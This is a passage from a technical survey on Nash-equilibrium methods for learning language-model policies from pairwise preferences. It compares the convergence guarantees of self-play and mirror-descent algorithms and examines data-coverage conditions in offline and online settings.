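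But the penalty also damps the circling. In the three-person cycle with an even reference, step size $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, mirror descent near the equilibrium reduces the KL divergence by about 18% a round. At $\tau = 0.001$ the pull towards $\mu$ is too weak to stop the circling, and the divergence grows by 0.7% a round unless the designer reduces the step size to about 0.2. Nash-MD gives almost the same figures in both cases, so in this game small steps stop the circling and the choice of opponent hardly matters.

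Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, proved that mirror descent does converge in the last iterate. With the same shrinking steps as Nash-MD, they obtain

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_T) \le \frac{32\,C^2}{\tau^2(T+1)}, \qquad C = \max(B\tau, 1),$$

where $B$ is an assumed bound on $|\log(\pi_t(y)/\mu(y))|$ during training. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption. For exact updates that start from $\mu$, however, it follows from the update itself. Compare $\log(\pi_t/\mu)$ for any two responses. Each step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta\tau$ and changes it by at most a further $\eta$, so a difference that starts at zero never exceeds $1/\tau$. We can therefore take $B = 1/\tau$, which gives $C = 1$, and the bound is only four times that of Nash-MD. The objection still applies to a neural network, which carries out each update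 only approximately.

With a fixed step size, mirror descent even has an advantage over Nash-MD. If it converges, it converges to the regularised equilibrium, whereas Nash-MD converges to the best response to a mixture. In the three-person cycle with reference probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium is about (0.63, 0.07, 0.30), but Nash-MD with $\eta = 5$ converges to about (0.65, 0.04, 0.31). This error disappears as the steps shrink, because the mixture then approaches the current policy.

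### Versions for neural networks

A language model can't update a table with one entry per response, so Munos and colleagues train its parameters $\theta$ by policy gradient. The model writes a response $y$, an opponent $\pi'$ writes $y'$, and the update moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big(P(y\succ y') - \tfrac12 - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big).$$

This update makes $y$ more likely if its win rate exceeds 1/2 by more than the penalty term. Subtracting 1/2 reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

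In Nash-MD-PG, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the reference policy, with weight $\beta$, and the current policy, with weight $1-\beta$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives self-play, and $\beta = 1$ gives training against the fixed reference. The theorem covers Nash-MD, which solves a whole optimisation problem where Nash-MD-PG takes a single gradient step. Nash-MD-PG also keeps $\beta$ constant, which produces the same kind of error as a fixed step size in Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting $\beta$ fall towards zero.

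Sampling from the mixture is also difficult because there are too many possible responses to list and rescale their probabilities. Munos and colleagues instead mix the current and reference models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a different distribution. Suppose both models begin with A half the time and with B otherwise, and they agree on everything after A. After B, the current model always continues with C, but the reference does so only 1% of the time. An equal geometric mixture of whole responses begins with A 91% of the time, compared with 50% for the token-by-token version. The method also has to run both models for every token.

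Nash-EMA-PG approximates fictitious play without storing old policies. Its opponent is a single network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of past parameters, so recent versions have the most weight. Averaging parameters differs from averaging policies. If one policy gives A and B equal probability and another has log-odds of 8 in favour of A, the average policy gives A 75% of the time, but a policy with the average log-odds of 4 gives it 98% of the time. The approximation is good when the versions are similar. Munos and colleagues do not prove that this method converges.

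### Turning each step into a regression

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), carries out mirror descent without estimating the win rate of any response. For a pair of responses, define

$$h_t(\pi,y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\mu(y)}{\mu(y')} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}.$$

The exact mirror descent step is the policy for which $h_t$ equals $\eta$ times the difference between the two responses' win rates against $\pi_t$. (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\eta$ for the step size.) To find it, the algorithm draws pairs from $\pi_t$, has the preference model or a judge pick a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and minimises the average of

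$$\Big(h_t(\pi,y_w,y_l) - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2.$$

Each comparison gives a crude target. With A, B and $\eta = 5$, the target for the log-odds of A is 2.5 when A wins and −2.5 when it loses. A wins with probability 0.7, so the average target is $0.7\times 2.5 - 0.3\times 2.5 = 1$, the correct step. With more responses, the regression also averages over opponents, because $h_t$ must be a difference between one number for $y$ and one for $y'$. This argument requires both responses to come from the current policy, which is easier to sample from than a geometric mixture.

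The convergence theorem assumes that every regression finds the exact minimum. This can fail with limited samples, because a response that the policy almost never gives almost never appears in a comparison. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a learner has to discover the preferences from such comparisons, the number of samples that standard iterative methods need can grow exponentially in $1/\tau$.

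Self-play IPO, also called online IPO, is a close relative that Daniele Calandriello and others introduced in 2024. IPO stands for identity preference optimisation, a method that originally used a fixed dataset. The online version draws $y$ and $y'$ from the current policy and takes gradient steps on

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\mu(y')}{\pi_\theta(y')\,\mu(y)} - \frac{p-1/2}{\tau}\Big)^2,$$

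where $p$ is 1 if $y$ wins and 0 otherwise. In the example with A and B, the targets are 5 and −5 and average to 2, the equilibrium log-odds. This is the INPO loss with $\eta = 1/\tau$. Minimising it completely for a fixed set of samples would jump all the way to the best response, so the method takes one gradient step and then draws new responses.

Tiapkin and colleagues show that these gradients match those of a simple self-play policy gradient, apart from a constant factor and a cap on extreme values. They prove that the last policy converges with high probability, even when the policy depends on shared parameters. When the policy is a table of probabilities for a single prompt, reaching a shortfall of $\epsilon$ in the penalised game takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ updates and $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. For a broader class of policies that handle many prompts, it takes on the order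 of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates and $1/\epsilon^4$ comparisons, which is about 100 million comparisons for $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constant factors.

Convergence is hard to prove because the best response changes whenever the policy does, so an update that improves the policy against its old opponent may leave it worse off against the new one. The proof assumes that the gradient stays large whenever the policy is far from equilibrium, which is hard to check for a language model. It also requires $\tau$ to exceed a threshold, which for a tabular policy depends on the smallest reference probability. Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether the threshold is necessary or only a feature of the proof.

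### Solving a sequence of easier games

Tiapkin and colleagues remove the threshold with the proximal point method, an optimisation technique from the 1970s. Each outer step solves the penalised game with an extra penalty of weight $\tau/\eta$ for moving away from the previous solution $\pi_k$. The two penalties act like one penalty of weight $\tau(1+1/\eta)$ towards a geometric mixture of $\mu$ and $\pi_k$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the combined weight is 1.1, and $\mu$ has a share of 1/11 in the mixture. Self-play is stable in this easier game even when it would not be in the original.

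The stronger penalty does not change the final answer, because the extra pull vanishes once $\pi_k$ stops moving. If each inner game leaves an error of at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{PP}}$, measured by how far the inner gradient is from its equilibrium condition, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_k) \le \Big(1+\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^{-k}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\mu) + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{PP}}}{\tau^2}.$$

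At $\eta = 0.1$, the first term shrinks a thousandfold in about 142 outer steps. The second term depends on the error in the inner solutions, which must be at most 0.00005 to keep the term below 0.01 at $\tau = 0.1$. The total numbers of updates and comparisons grow with $1/\epsilon$ at the same rates as for self-play IPO, but this procedure places no lower limit on $\tau$.

The practical version, Nash Prox, keeps a second network that slowly follows the trained one and adds a penalty for moving away from it, instead of solving each inner game. It otherwise resembles self-play IPO. In a synthetic game with random preferences for each prompt, Nash Prox reached a lower shortfall than Nash-MD, self-play IPO and extragradient preference optimisation. The shortfalls of those three methods each rose at times during training, which suggests that the stability problem is real.

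### Looking ahead before each step

Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), which Zhou and colleagues adapted from a 2021 algorithm by Shicong Cen and others, deals with the circling directly. It first takes a trial step of mirror descent to a policy $\pi_{t+1/2}$. It then returns to $\pi_t$ and takes the real step against the trial policy:

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t(y) + \eta\tau\log\mu(y) + \eta P(y\succ\pi_{t+1/2}) + c.$$

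Each policy thus responds to approximately its opponent's next policy. In the three-person cycle with $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.001$, EGPO moves inwards by 1.1% a round, whereas mirror descent drifts outwards by 0.7%.

With exact win rates, Zhou and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_T) \le (1-\eta\tau)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_0).$$

Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence, because the error follows a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against the number of steps. Each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps, whereas under a $1/T$ bound each digit takes ten times as many steps as the one before.

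However, the theorem requires $\eta \le 1/(\tau + 2N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of responses. At $\tau = 0.1$, reducing the divergence from 5 to 0.01 takes about 440 steps when $N = 3$ but about 124,000 when $N = 1{,}000$, more than the 80,000 that Nash-MD's theorem gives. For whole texts, $N$ is so large that the guarantee is not useful.

This dependence on $N$ seems avoidable. The proof bounds an interaction between policies by the largest row sum of the preference matrix, which can be as large as $N$. The matrix's largest single entry, which is at most 1, would suffice. Replacing $N$ with 1 reduces the number of steps to about 190 for any number of responses.

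EGPO can also approach a von Neumann winner of the original game. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty that shrinks with the target $\epsilon$, its last policy reaches a duality gap of $\epsilon$ in on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps, up to logarithmic factors and the same factor of $N$. Averaging the policies from ordinary self-play takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps to reach the same gap.

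### Linear convergence without a penalty

A penalised method stops short of the von Neumann winner unless the penalty shrinks too. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study a method that needs no penalty, optimistic multiplicative weights. It also takes a trial step, but uses the previous trial policy to predict the opponent:

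$$\log\pi_{t+1/2}(y) = \log\pi_t(y) + \eta P(y\succ\pi_{t-1/2}) + c,$$

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y) = \log\pi_t(y) + \eta P(y\succ\pi_{t+1/2}) + c'.$$

Each round of optimistic self-play needs only one new set of win rates, since the trial step reuses the last set, while EGPO needs two. Near the equilibrium of the three-person cycle with $\eta = 1$, plain self-play moves about 0.9% further from the even mix each round, while the optimistic version moves about 0.9% closer.

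Chen and colleagues prove that, after a burn-in period of $T_0$ rounds, the last policy converges linearly to a von Neumann winner:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t) \le p_{\min}\exp\Big(-O\Big(\frac{\eta^2\,p_{\min}^3\,C_P^2}{1-4\eta^2L^2}\,(t-T_0)\Big)\Big).$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the winner gives to any response, $L$ is the largest margin above 1/2 in any pair, and $\eta$ must be below $1/(2L)$. The constant $C_P$ is the smallest ratio, over all policies that are not winners, of the best response's margin to the policy's distance from the nearest winner. For example, the policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is a total distance of 0.133 from the even mix, and the best response to it has a margin of 0.0167, which gives a ratio of 1/8. No policy in that game has a smaller ratio, so $C_P = 1/8$.

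With these values and $\eta = 1$, the formula gives a reduction of about 0.065% per round, about 14 times slower than the actual rate near the equilibrium. The bound on the burn-in is even looser. Starting from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it is about 6.5 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Chen and colleagues say that neither bound is tight, but both are far better than the earlier ones, which grew exponentially in $1/p_{\min}$. For a game whose winner gives ten responses equal probability, the earlier burn-in bound contains a factor of $10^{40}$, and the new one replaces it with $p_{\min}^{-6}$, or a million.

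How fast this method's last policy converges must depend partly on the particular game. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Yang Cai and others that it can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when each player has only two actions.

The theorem also requires a von Neumann winner with full support, meaning one that gives every response a positive probability. This is a severe condition, because such a winner must tie with every response. If it beat one of them, the same distribution with that response removed would beat it, and nothing beats a von Neumann winner. For a language model, every meaningless string would have to tie with the winner. In the example with A and B, the theorem applies only if judges split exactly evenly. For any even number of responses, a typical antisymmetric preference matrix has no full-support winner, so the condition holds only by coincidence.

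### The guarantees side by side

The rates in the table are for exact win rates, except for the two methods of Tiapkin and colleagues, whose rates allow for sampled comparisons. Except for self-play, each method's guarantee applies to its last policy.

| Method | Target | Guarantee | Main condition or hidden constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with Hedge | Original | Gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ | Only for the average policy |
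| Nash-MD | Regularised | KL at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ | Shrinking steps |
| INPO | Regularised | KL at most $32C^2/(\tau^2(T+1))$ | Bounded log-ratios; $C=1$ for exact updates |
| Self-play IPO | Regularised | Shortfall $\epsilon$ in about $1/\epsilon$ to $1/\epsilon^2$ updates | $\tau$ above a threshold |
| Proximal point with self-play | Regularised | Same orders as self-play IPO | No threshold, but accurate inner solutions |
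| EGPO | Regularised | KL shrinks by $1-\eta\tau$ per step | $\eta$ at most about $1/(2N)$ |
| EGPO with a shrinking penalty | Original | Gap $\epsilon$ in about $1/\epsilon$ steps | Uniform reference; factor of $N$ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Linear after burn-in | Full support; constants depend on the game |

Fast rates are also harder to keep when an algorithm has to estimate win rates from samples, even if it can query the preference model without limit. Zhou and colleagues show that EGPO keeps its linear rate under this noise but has an added constant error of $4\sigma^2\log(3N)/\tau$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in each estimated win rate. If each estimate uses $m$ yes-or-no comparisons, $\sigma^2$ is about $1/(4m)$. With $N = 1{,}000$ responses and $\tau = 0.1$, reducing the added error to 0.01 takes about 8,000 comparisons per response in every half-step.

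A second source of error is nested optimisation, in which each update is a separate optimisation problem that a network solves only approximately. Zhou and colleagues avoid it by writing each of EGPO's two half-steps as a single gradient step on an IPO loss. The equivalence holds if the pairs are sampled uniformly over responses. Sampling them from the current policy would scale each response's update by its probability, so rare responses would hardly be updated. But uniform sampling, like a uniform reference, is unsuitable for text, so a practical version has to approximate uniform sampling.

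In simulations on small games, the errors follow the theory fairly closely. Zhou and colleagues found that EGPO's error fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while Nash-MD with a constant mixture levelled off at a larger error. EGPO's advantage was greatest at $\tau = 0.01$, the weakest penalty they tried, and at stronger penalties mirror descent did about as well. Chen and colleagues tested tabular policies on random games with 10 responses and neural-network policies on random games with 100. Optimistic multiplicative weights converged linearly in every tabular game and did best with networks, while the penalised methods stalled at an error set by the penalty. Three methods with nested optimisation failed to converge with ten inner steps per update, although they took three to ten times as long to run as the others. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to repeat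 the test on a large language model.

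## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

A developer has to fit a preference model to data before computing an equilibrium. In the offline setting, the data are a fixed set of $n$ comparisons, and the learner can't ask for more. Ye and colleagues explain why fitting a model and then solving its game can go wrong. A finite dataset leaves the win rates of some pairs uncertain, and an equilibrium policy favours responses with high predicted win rates, including responses whose predicted rates are high only by mistake.

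This happened in the earlier version of the three-person cycle when there were only about two comparisons between $y_2$ and $y_3$. When $y_3$ won both by luck, the fitted game's von Neumann winner always gave $y_3$, although $y_2$ usually beats $y_3$.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Ye and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, a standard principle in offline reinforcement learning. It values each policy at the lowest level that the data still allow. As before, the learner has a finite class $\mathcal P$ of candidate preference functions that contains the true one. The algorithm has three steps:

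1. Find the candidate $\hat P$ that makes the recorded answers most probable.
2. Keep every candidate $P'$ whose predictions for the recorded pairs are close to those of $\hat P$. The squared differences, added up over all $n$ comparisons, may not exceed $\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)$. The surviving candidates form the version space.
3. Score each policy by its lowest penalised preference over all opponents and all models in the version space, and output the policy with the highest score.

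With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit in step 2 is 16.8. In the example, changing the win rate of $y_3$ over $y_2$ from 1 to 0 adds only 2 to the sum, so the version space can contain models with any value for this pair. If all of these models are right about the other pairs and there is no KL penalty, the pessimistic policy gives $y_1$ 60% of the time and $y_3$ 40% of the time. It wins at least 40% of its comparisons whatever the missing win rate is. A policy that always gives $y_3$ wins a third of its comparisons with $y_2$, but the data don't rule out that it wins none. The even mix would win half, but the learner doesn't have the data to find it.

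The proof that this works is short. Let $G(\pi)$ be the lowest penalised preference of $\pi$ over all opponents under the true preferences, and let $\underline G(\pi)$ be its score in step 3. The version space contains the true function with high probability, so $\underline G(\pi) \le G(\pi)$ for every policy. The output $\hat\pi$ has the highest score, which is at least that of the regularised equilibrium $\pi_\tau$. Since $G(\pi_\tau) = 1/2$, the shortfall of the output satisfies

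$$\tfrac12 - G(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \tfrac12 - \underline G(\hat\pi) \;\le\; G(\pi_\tau) - \underline G(\pi_\tau).$$

The right side involves only the equilibrium policy. The data need not be informative about the thousands of bad policies, because pessimism stops the learner from choosing one whose estimate is high only by chance.

Step 3 is hard to compute because it searches over policies, opponents and models at once. Ye and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts an uncertainty bonus from the predicted win rate of each pair. They consider bonuses easier to approximate in practice, but this version needs a reliable measure of uncertainty for every pair, and its coverage requirement is somewhat stricter.

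### How many comparisons the theorem asks for

The bound on the shortfall given earlier, $4\sqrt{2\,C\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)/n}$, is Theorem 1 of Ye and colleagues and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million candidates, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 10$, a shortfall of 0.1 requires about 540,000 comparisons. A shortfall of 0.05 requires four times as many. (The proof supports a factor of $2\sqrt2$ in place of 4, which would halve both numbers.)

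The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how far errors can grow between the data and the comparisons that matter:

$$C = \max_{\pi'}\,\sup_{P'\in\mathcal P}\; \frac{\big(P'(\pi_\tau\succ\pi') - \hat P(\pi_\tau\succ\pi')\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(P'(y\succ y') - \hat P(y\succ y'))^2\big]}.$$

The denominator is the average squared difference between two models on pairs drawn like those in the data. The numerator is their squared difference on the equilibrium policy against some opponent. Suppose the equilibrium policy always gives one response, an opponent always gives another, and this pair makes up 1% of the data. Two models that differ only on this pair give a ratio of 100, and the theorem then requires 5.4 million comparisons. If the candidates share some structure, such as a few features that determine every win rate, two models can't differ on just one pair, and $C$ may be much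 smaller.

### Why the data must cover every opponent

With a single learner and a fixed reward, pessimism needs data only on the best policy. The coefficient above requires broader coverage because it takes the maximum over all opponents $\pi'$. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) prove that games need this broader coverage. Their condition, unilateral coverage, requires data on every pair of strategies in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. They show that this condition is sufficient, and that the game can be unsolvable if the dataset misses even one such pair.

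Their counterexample has two actions per player, and the table gives the payoff to the row player, which the column player tries to minimise.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data cover every cell except the lower left. The equilibrium is row 1 and column 1 if the missing payoff is 0, and row 2 and column 2 if it is 1. The data include both of these cells, but more samples from the same three cells cannot show which one is the equilibrium. The best compromise is for both players to mix evenly, which leaves a duality gap of 0.25 in either case.

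This game isn't antisymmetric, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that data on the winner alone are also insufficient for general preference games, which are. For example, suppose responses A and B tie, and response C always beats one of them but beats the other only 25% of the time. The data contain only A and B. Whichever of the two usually beats C is a von Neumann winner and appears in half of the data, but the learner can't tell which one it is. The safest policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time, and some response still beats it 58% of the time.

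We can't verify that B is a von Neumann winner without knowing how B does against C, and the data don't include that comparison.

Unilateral coverage is a worst-case requirement, and a particular problem may need less. Ye and colleagues give a refined bound in which the learner can replace a poorly covered opponent with a well-covered one, but the difference in their strength is added to the bound. If the equilibrium policy scores 0.40 against the strongest opponent under the pessimistic model and 0.42 against a well-covered opponent, the bound uses the second opponent's coverage and adds 0.02.

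### Coverage in language models

Ye and colleagues doubt that any realistic dataset covers a language model's equilibrium policy. They cite an experiment by Bai and others in which the new policy's probability for a response, divided by the reference policy's, averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, during training. With $C$ that large, the example above would need about $4\times10^{15}$ comparisons. They also used Gemma-7B-it as the data source for training the smaller Gemma-2B-it, and found that the KL divergence between the two averaged 456.4 over 15,000 prompts. They conclude that the coefficient probably becomes extremely large in practice, and that the learner should collect new data instead.

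The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from training on a reward. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the $e^{1/\tau}$ limit on how far the regularised equilibrium can change the reference odds also applies to the probability of each response. A ratio of $e^{25}$ is therefore possible only if $\tau$ is at most 0.04. The Gemma figure is harder to discount, because this limit does not apply to data from a different model.

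Both figures also concern the probabilities of exact texts, which give only an upper limit on $C$. Two models may write an equally good answer in different words, and a preference model trained on one wording may judge the other correctly. That depends on how well it generalises, which a ratio of probabilities doesn't measure.

### Solving the fitted game after all

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove that the obvious plan works in the penalised game if the data satisfy unilateral coverage. Their algorithm fits a preference function $\hat P$ by least squares, recording each answer as 1 or 0, and then outputs the regularised equilibrium $\hat\pi$ of the fitted game. The bound on its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, whereas Ye and colleagues' bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Reducing the bound to a tenth of its size therefore takes ten times as much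 data instead of a hundred times as much.

The example with A and B shows where the improvement comes from. At $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium gives A with probability 0.881. If the fitted win rate is 0.72 instead of the true 0.7, the learner gives A with probability 0.900, and its shortfall is 0.0002. If the fitted rate is 0.74, twice as far off, the shortfall is 0.0007, nearly four times as large. The penalised objective is flat near its maximum, so for small errors the shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

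For preference games, the general proof reduces to three steps. Let $E(y,\pi) = \hat P(y\succ\pi) - P(y\succ\pi)$ be the error in the predicted win rate of $y$ against $\pi$.

The first step uses the penalty. Let $r$ be the true best response to $\hat\pi$. A policy falls short of the best response by exactly $\tau$ times its KL divergence from it, so the shortfall of $\hat\pi$ is $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi, r)$. Both policies have the exponential form, one with fitted win rates and the other with true ones, so apart from a constant their log-probabilities differ by $E(y,\hat\pi)/\tau$. The KL divergence is at most half the square of the largest such difference, which gives

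$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\max_y E(y,\hat\pi)^2.$$

This already contains the square, but it refers to errors against the learned policy, which the data may not cover. The second step therefore compares $\hat\pi$ with the true equilibrium. Subtracting one equilibrium equation from the other, multiplying by $\hat\pi(y)-\pi_\tau(y)$ and adding up, as in the proof that the equilibrium is unique, gives

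$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi,\pi_\tau) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\hat\pi) = \frac1\tau\sum_y \big(\hat\pi(y)-\pi_\tau(y)\big)\,E(y,\pi_\tau).$$

Skew symmetry eliminates the term containing the fitted preferences between all the responses on which the two policies differ, because each pair appears in it twice with opposite signs. Only errors against the true equilibrium remain, and unilateral coverage controls these. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest of them, the total difference between the two policies' probabilities is at most $\varepsilon/\tau$.

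Finally, the errors against $\hat\pi$ can exceed those against $\pi_\tau$ only as far as the two policies differ, so they are at most $(1+1/\tau)\,\varepsilon$. Substituting this into the first bound gives

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \Big(\frac1\tau + \frac1{\tau^3}\Big)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Least squares makes the average squared error on the data shrink like $\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)/n$, and coverage gives the same rate for $\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by $C$. This leads to the bound in Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 4, which is of order $(1/\tau + 1/\tau^3)\,C\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)/n$.

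Solving the fitted game exactly may take a lot of computation, so they also analyse self-play on it, using the mirror descent update described earlier. After $T$ rounds, the last pair of policies has the same guarantee with an added error of at most $24/(\tau\sqrt{T+1})$. At $\tau = 0.1$, reducing this error to 0.1 would take about six million rounds, though none of them requires a new human answer.

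### The price of a weak penalty

Whether the faster rate is useful depends on the factor $1/\tau^3$. The table shows how many comparisons each bound requires for a shortfall of 0.01, again with a million candidates, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 10$. The middle column omits constant factors.

| $\tau$ | Fitted game | Pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,000 | 54 million |
| 0.1 | 17 million | 54 million |
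| 0.01 | 17 billion | 54 million |

The constants in Zhang and colleagues' proof, which allows for noisier feedback than yes-or-no answers, would multiply the middle column by a few hundred. Their coverage coefficient is also at least as large as Ye and colleagues', because it takes the worst disagreement for each pair before averaging. At $\tau = 0.1$, their proven guarantee is therefore better only for very small target errors. A developer who wants to approach a von Neumann winner has to shrink $\tau$ along with the target error $\epsilon$, and the number of comparisons then grows like $1/\epsilon^4$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for pessimism.

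*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example of how a penalised policy can exploit a wrong model. It uses rewards, but the mechanism is the same for preferences. Suppose the reference policy gives a decent response half the time, each of two risky responses 5% of the time, and a worthless one otherwise. The decent response has a reward of 0.5. One risky response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. There is a 12% chance that neither risky response appears in ten comparisons, and the learner may then settle on the wrong reward function. At $\tau = 0.1$, the resulting policy gives the bad risky response 94% of the time. Its average reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy.

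The example doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because in the general version each risky response has probability $1/(2n)$ under the reference. The coverage coefficient therefore grows as fast as the dataset, and their bound never becomes small. But the example does show that the claim "no pessimism needed" depends on coverage. The paper's own remedy is to add a chi-squared penalty. This penalty depends on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, whereas KL depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so raising a rare response to a high probability incurs a much larger penalty.

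Wu and colleagues proved a $1/n$ rate without pessimism for general preferences before Zhang and colleagues did, although Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the first of its kind for penalised games. The two algorithms are nearly the same, except that Wu and colleagues use a maximum likelihood fit instead of least squares. The main difference is that Wu and colleagues need the data to cover only pairs in which both responses come from the reference policy, and use the limit of $e^{1/\tau}$ to extend the accuracy on those pairs to the equilibrium. If the data come from $\mu$ itself, their coverage coefficient is 1, but the other factor in their bound grows exponentially in $1/\tau$, from about 95,000 at $\tau = 1$ to about $10^{39}$ at $\tau = 0.1$.

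### Several steps and several players

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games of $H$ steps. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits the value of every pair of actions by least squares to the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state, then solves the penalised game at each state. The duality gap again shrinks like $1/n$ under unilateral coverage, while three earlier pessimistic methods for games without a penalty had rates of $1/\sqrt n$. Replacing the exact solver with self-play adds an error of order $1/\sqrt T$.

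This doesn't yet solve preference tasks with several steps. In Chen and colleagues' games, both players see a common state. In the two-copy game, that state would contain both players' states, so a policy that uses it would break the rule that neither player may look at the other's copy.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) drops the assumption that one player's gain is another's loss. Each of $m$ players has a separate reward and reference policy. Solving the fitted game still gives an error that shrinks like $1/n$, because each player's policy is an exact best response in that game. The errors in valuing a player's best response and the player's actual policy then cancel to first order. Nash equilibria of such games are often too hard to compute, so the paper also gives an iterative method for coarse correlated equilibria,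 in which the players may coordinate their choices. The statistical error of this method shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, because the cancellation requires players to act independently.

They also object to unilateral coverage itself. The condition depends on the equilibrium the learner is trying to find, so nobody can check in advance whether a dataset satisfies it. The theorems remain valid, and the algorithms can run without knowing $C$, but a developer can't tell whether the guarantee is informative for a given dataset. Chen and Zhang instead require data on every case in which one player deviates while the others follow their reference policies. Those policies are known, so a developer can estimate the corresponding coverage coefficient. The bound then includes a factor of $e^{m/\tau}$, which for two players is about 7 at $\tau = 1$ and 500 million at $\tau = 0.1$.

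For language models, the checkable condition may be false. A deviating player can always give the same text, so if the data come from the reference policies, the coefficient is at least one divided by that text's probability. For a text with probability $e^{-200}$, the coefficient is at least $e^{200}$. Wu and colleagues' condition avoids this problem because it involves no deviations.

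## Learning while new comparisons can be collected

A fixed dataset probably never covers every comparison that a language model's equilibrium policy depends on. Ye and colleagues therefore also study an online setting, in which the learner can choose responses during training and ask judges to compare them. Updating a large model after every answer would be impractical, so the learner works in $T$ rounds. At the start of each round, it chooses two policies using all the answers so far. It then draws $m$ prompts, samples one response per prompt from each policy, and collects $m$ yes-or-no answers.

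### A main agent and an enhancer

One of the two policies, the main agent, is the regularised equilibrium of the preference model that best fits the data, computed without adjusting for uncertainty in that model. This is the policy the developer ultimately wants. The other policy, the enhancer, doesn't have to be good, because its purpose is to supply responses whose comparison with the main agent's is as informative as possible.

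For example, suppose the reference policy gives one response, $y^*$, with probability $e^{-25}$, or about one in 72 billion, and all its other responses tie with one another. The class contains two candidate preference functions. Under the true one, $y^*$ always beats every other response, and under the other it always loses. At $\tau = 0.01$, the true equilibrium multiplies the odds of $y^*$ by $e^{50}$, so it gives $y^*$ almost always. But a learner that starts with the wrong candidate and samples only from policies close to the reference will practically never see $y^*$, and so never discover its mistake.

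To avoid this, the learner needs a measure of what a comparison could teach. Let $\hat P_t$ be the fitted model in round $t$. The information ratio of a policy pair is

$$\Gamma_t(\pi,\pi') = \sup_{P'\in\mathcal P}\; \frac{\big|P'(\pi\succ\pi')-\hat P_t(\pi\succ\pi')\big|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{s<t}\mathbb E_s\big[(P'(y\succ y')-\hat P_t(y\succ y'))^2\big]}},$$

where $\mathbb E_s$ averages over the pairs of responses drawn in round $s$ and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The numerator is a candidate's disagreement with the fitted model about a new match, and the denominator is their disagreement over the comparisons already made. The ratio is high when some candidate has agreed with the fitted model so far but predicts a different result for the new match. Algorithm 2 of Ye and colleagues makes the enhancer the policy with the highest ratio against the main agent, using the recorded pairs to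 estimate the averages.

In the example, an enhancer that almost always gives $y^*$ has a numerator of 1. With $\lambda = 0.0011$ and no data, its ratio is 30, so the learner compares $y^*$ with ordinary responses in the first round. The ratio for this match falls to 1.0 after one such round and to 0.71 after two.

The eluder coefficient limits how long the ratio can stay high:

$$d(\lambda,T) = \sup \sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(1,\,\Gamma_t(\pi_t,\pi'_t)^2\big),$$

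where the supremum is over all sequences of policy pairs. It is a relative of the eluder dimension, but it adds up the sizes of the surprises instead of counting them.

### Why some round must produce a good policy

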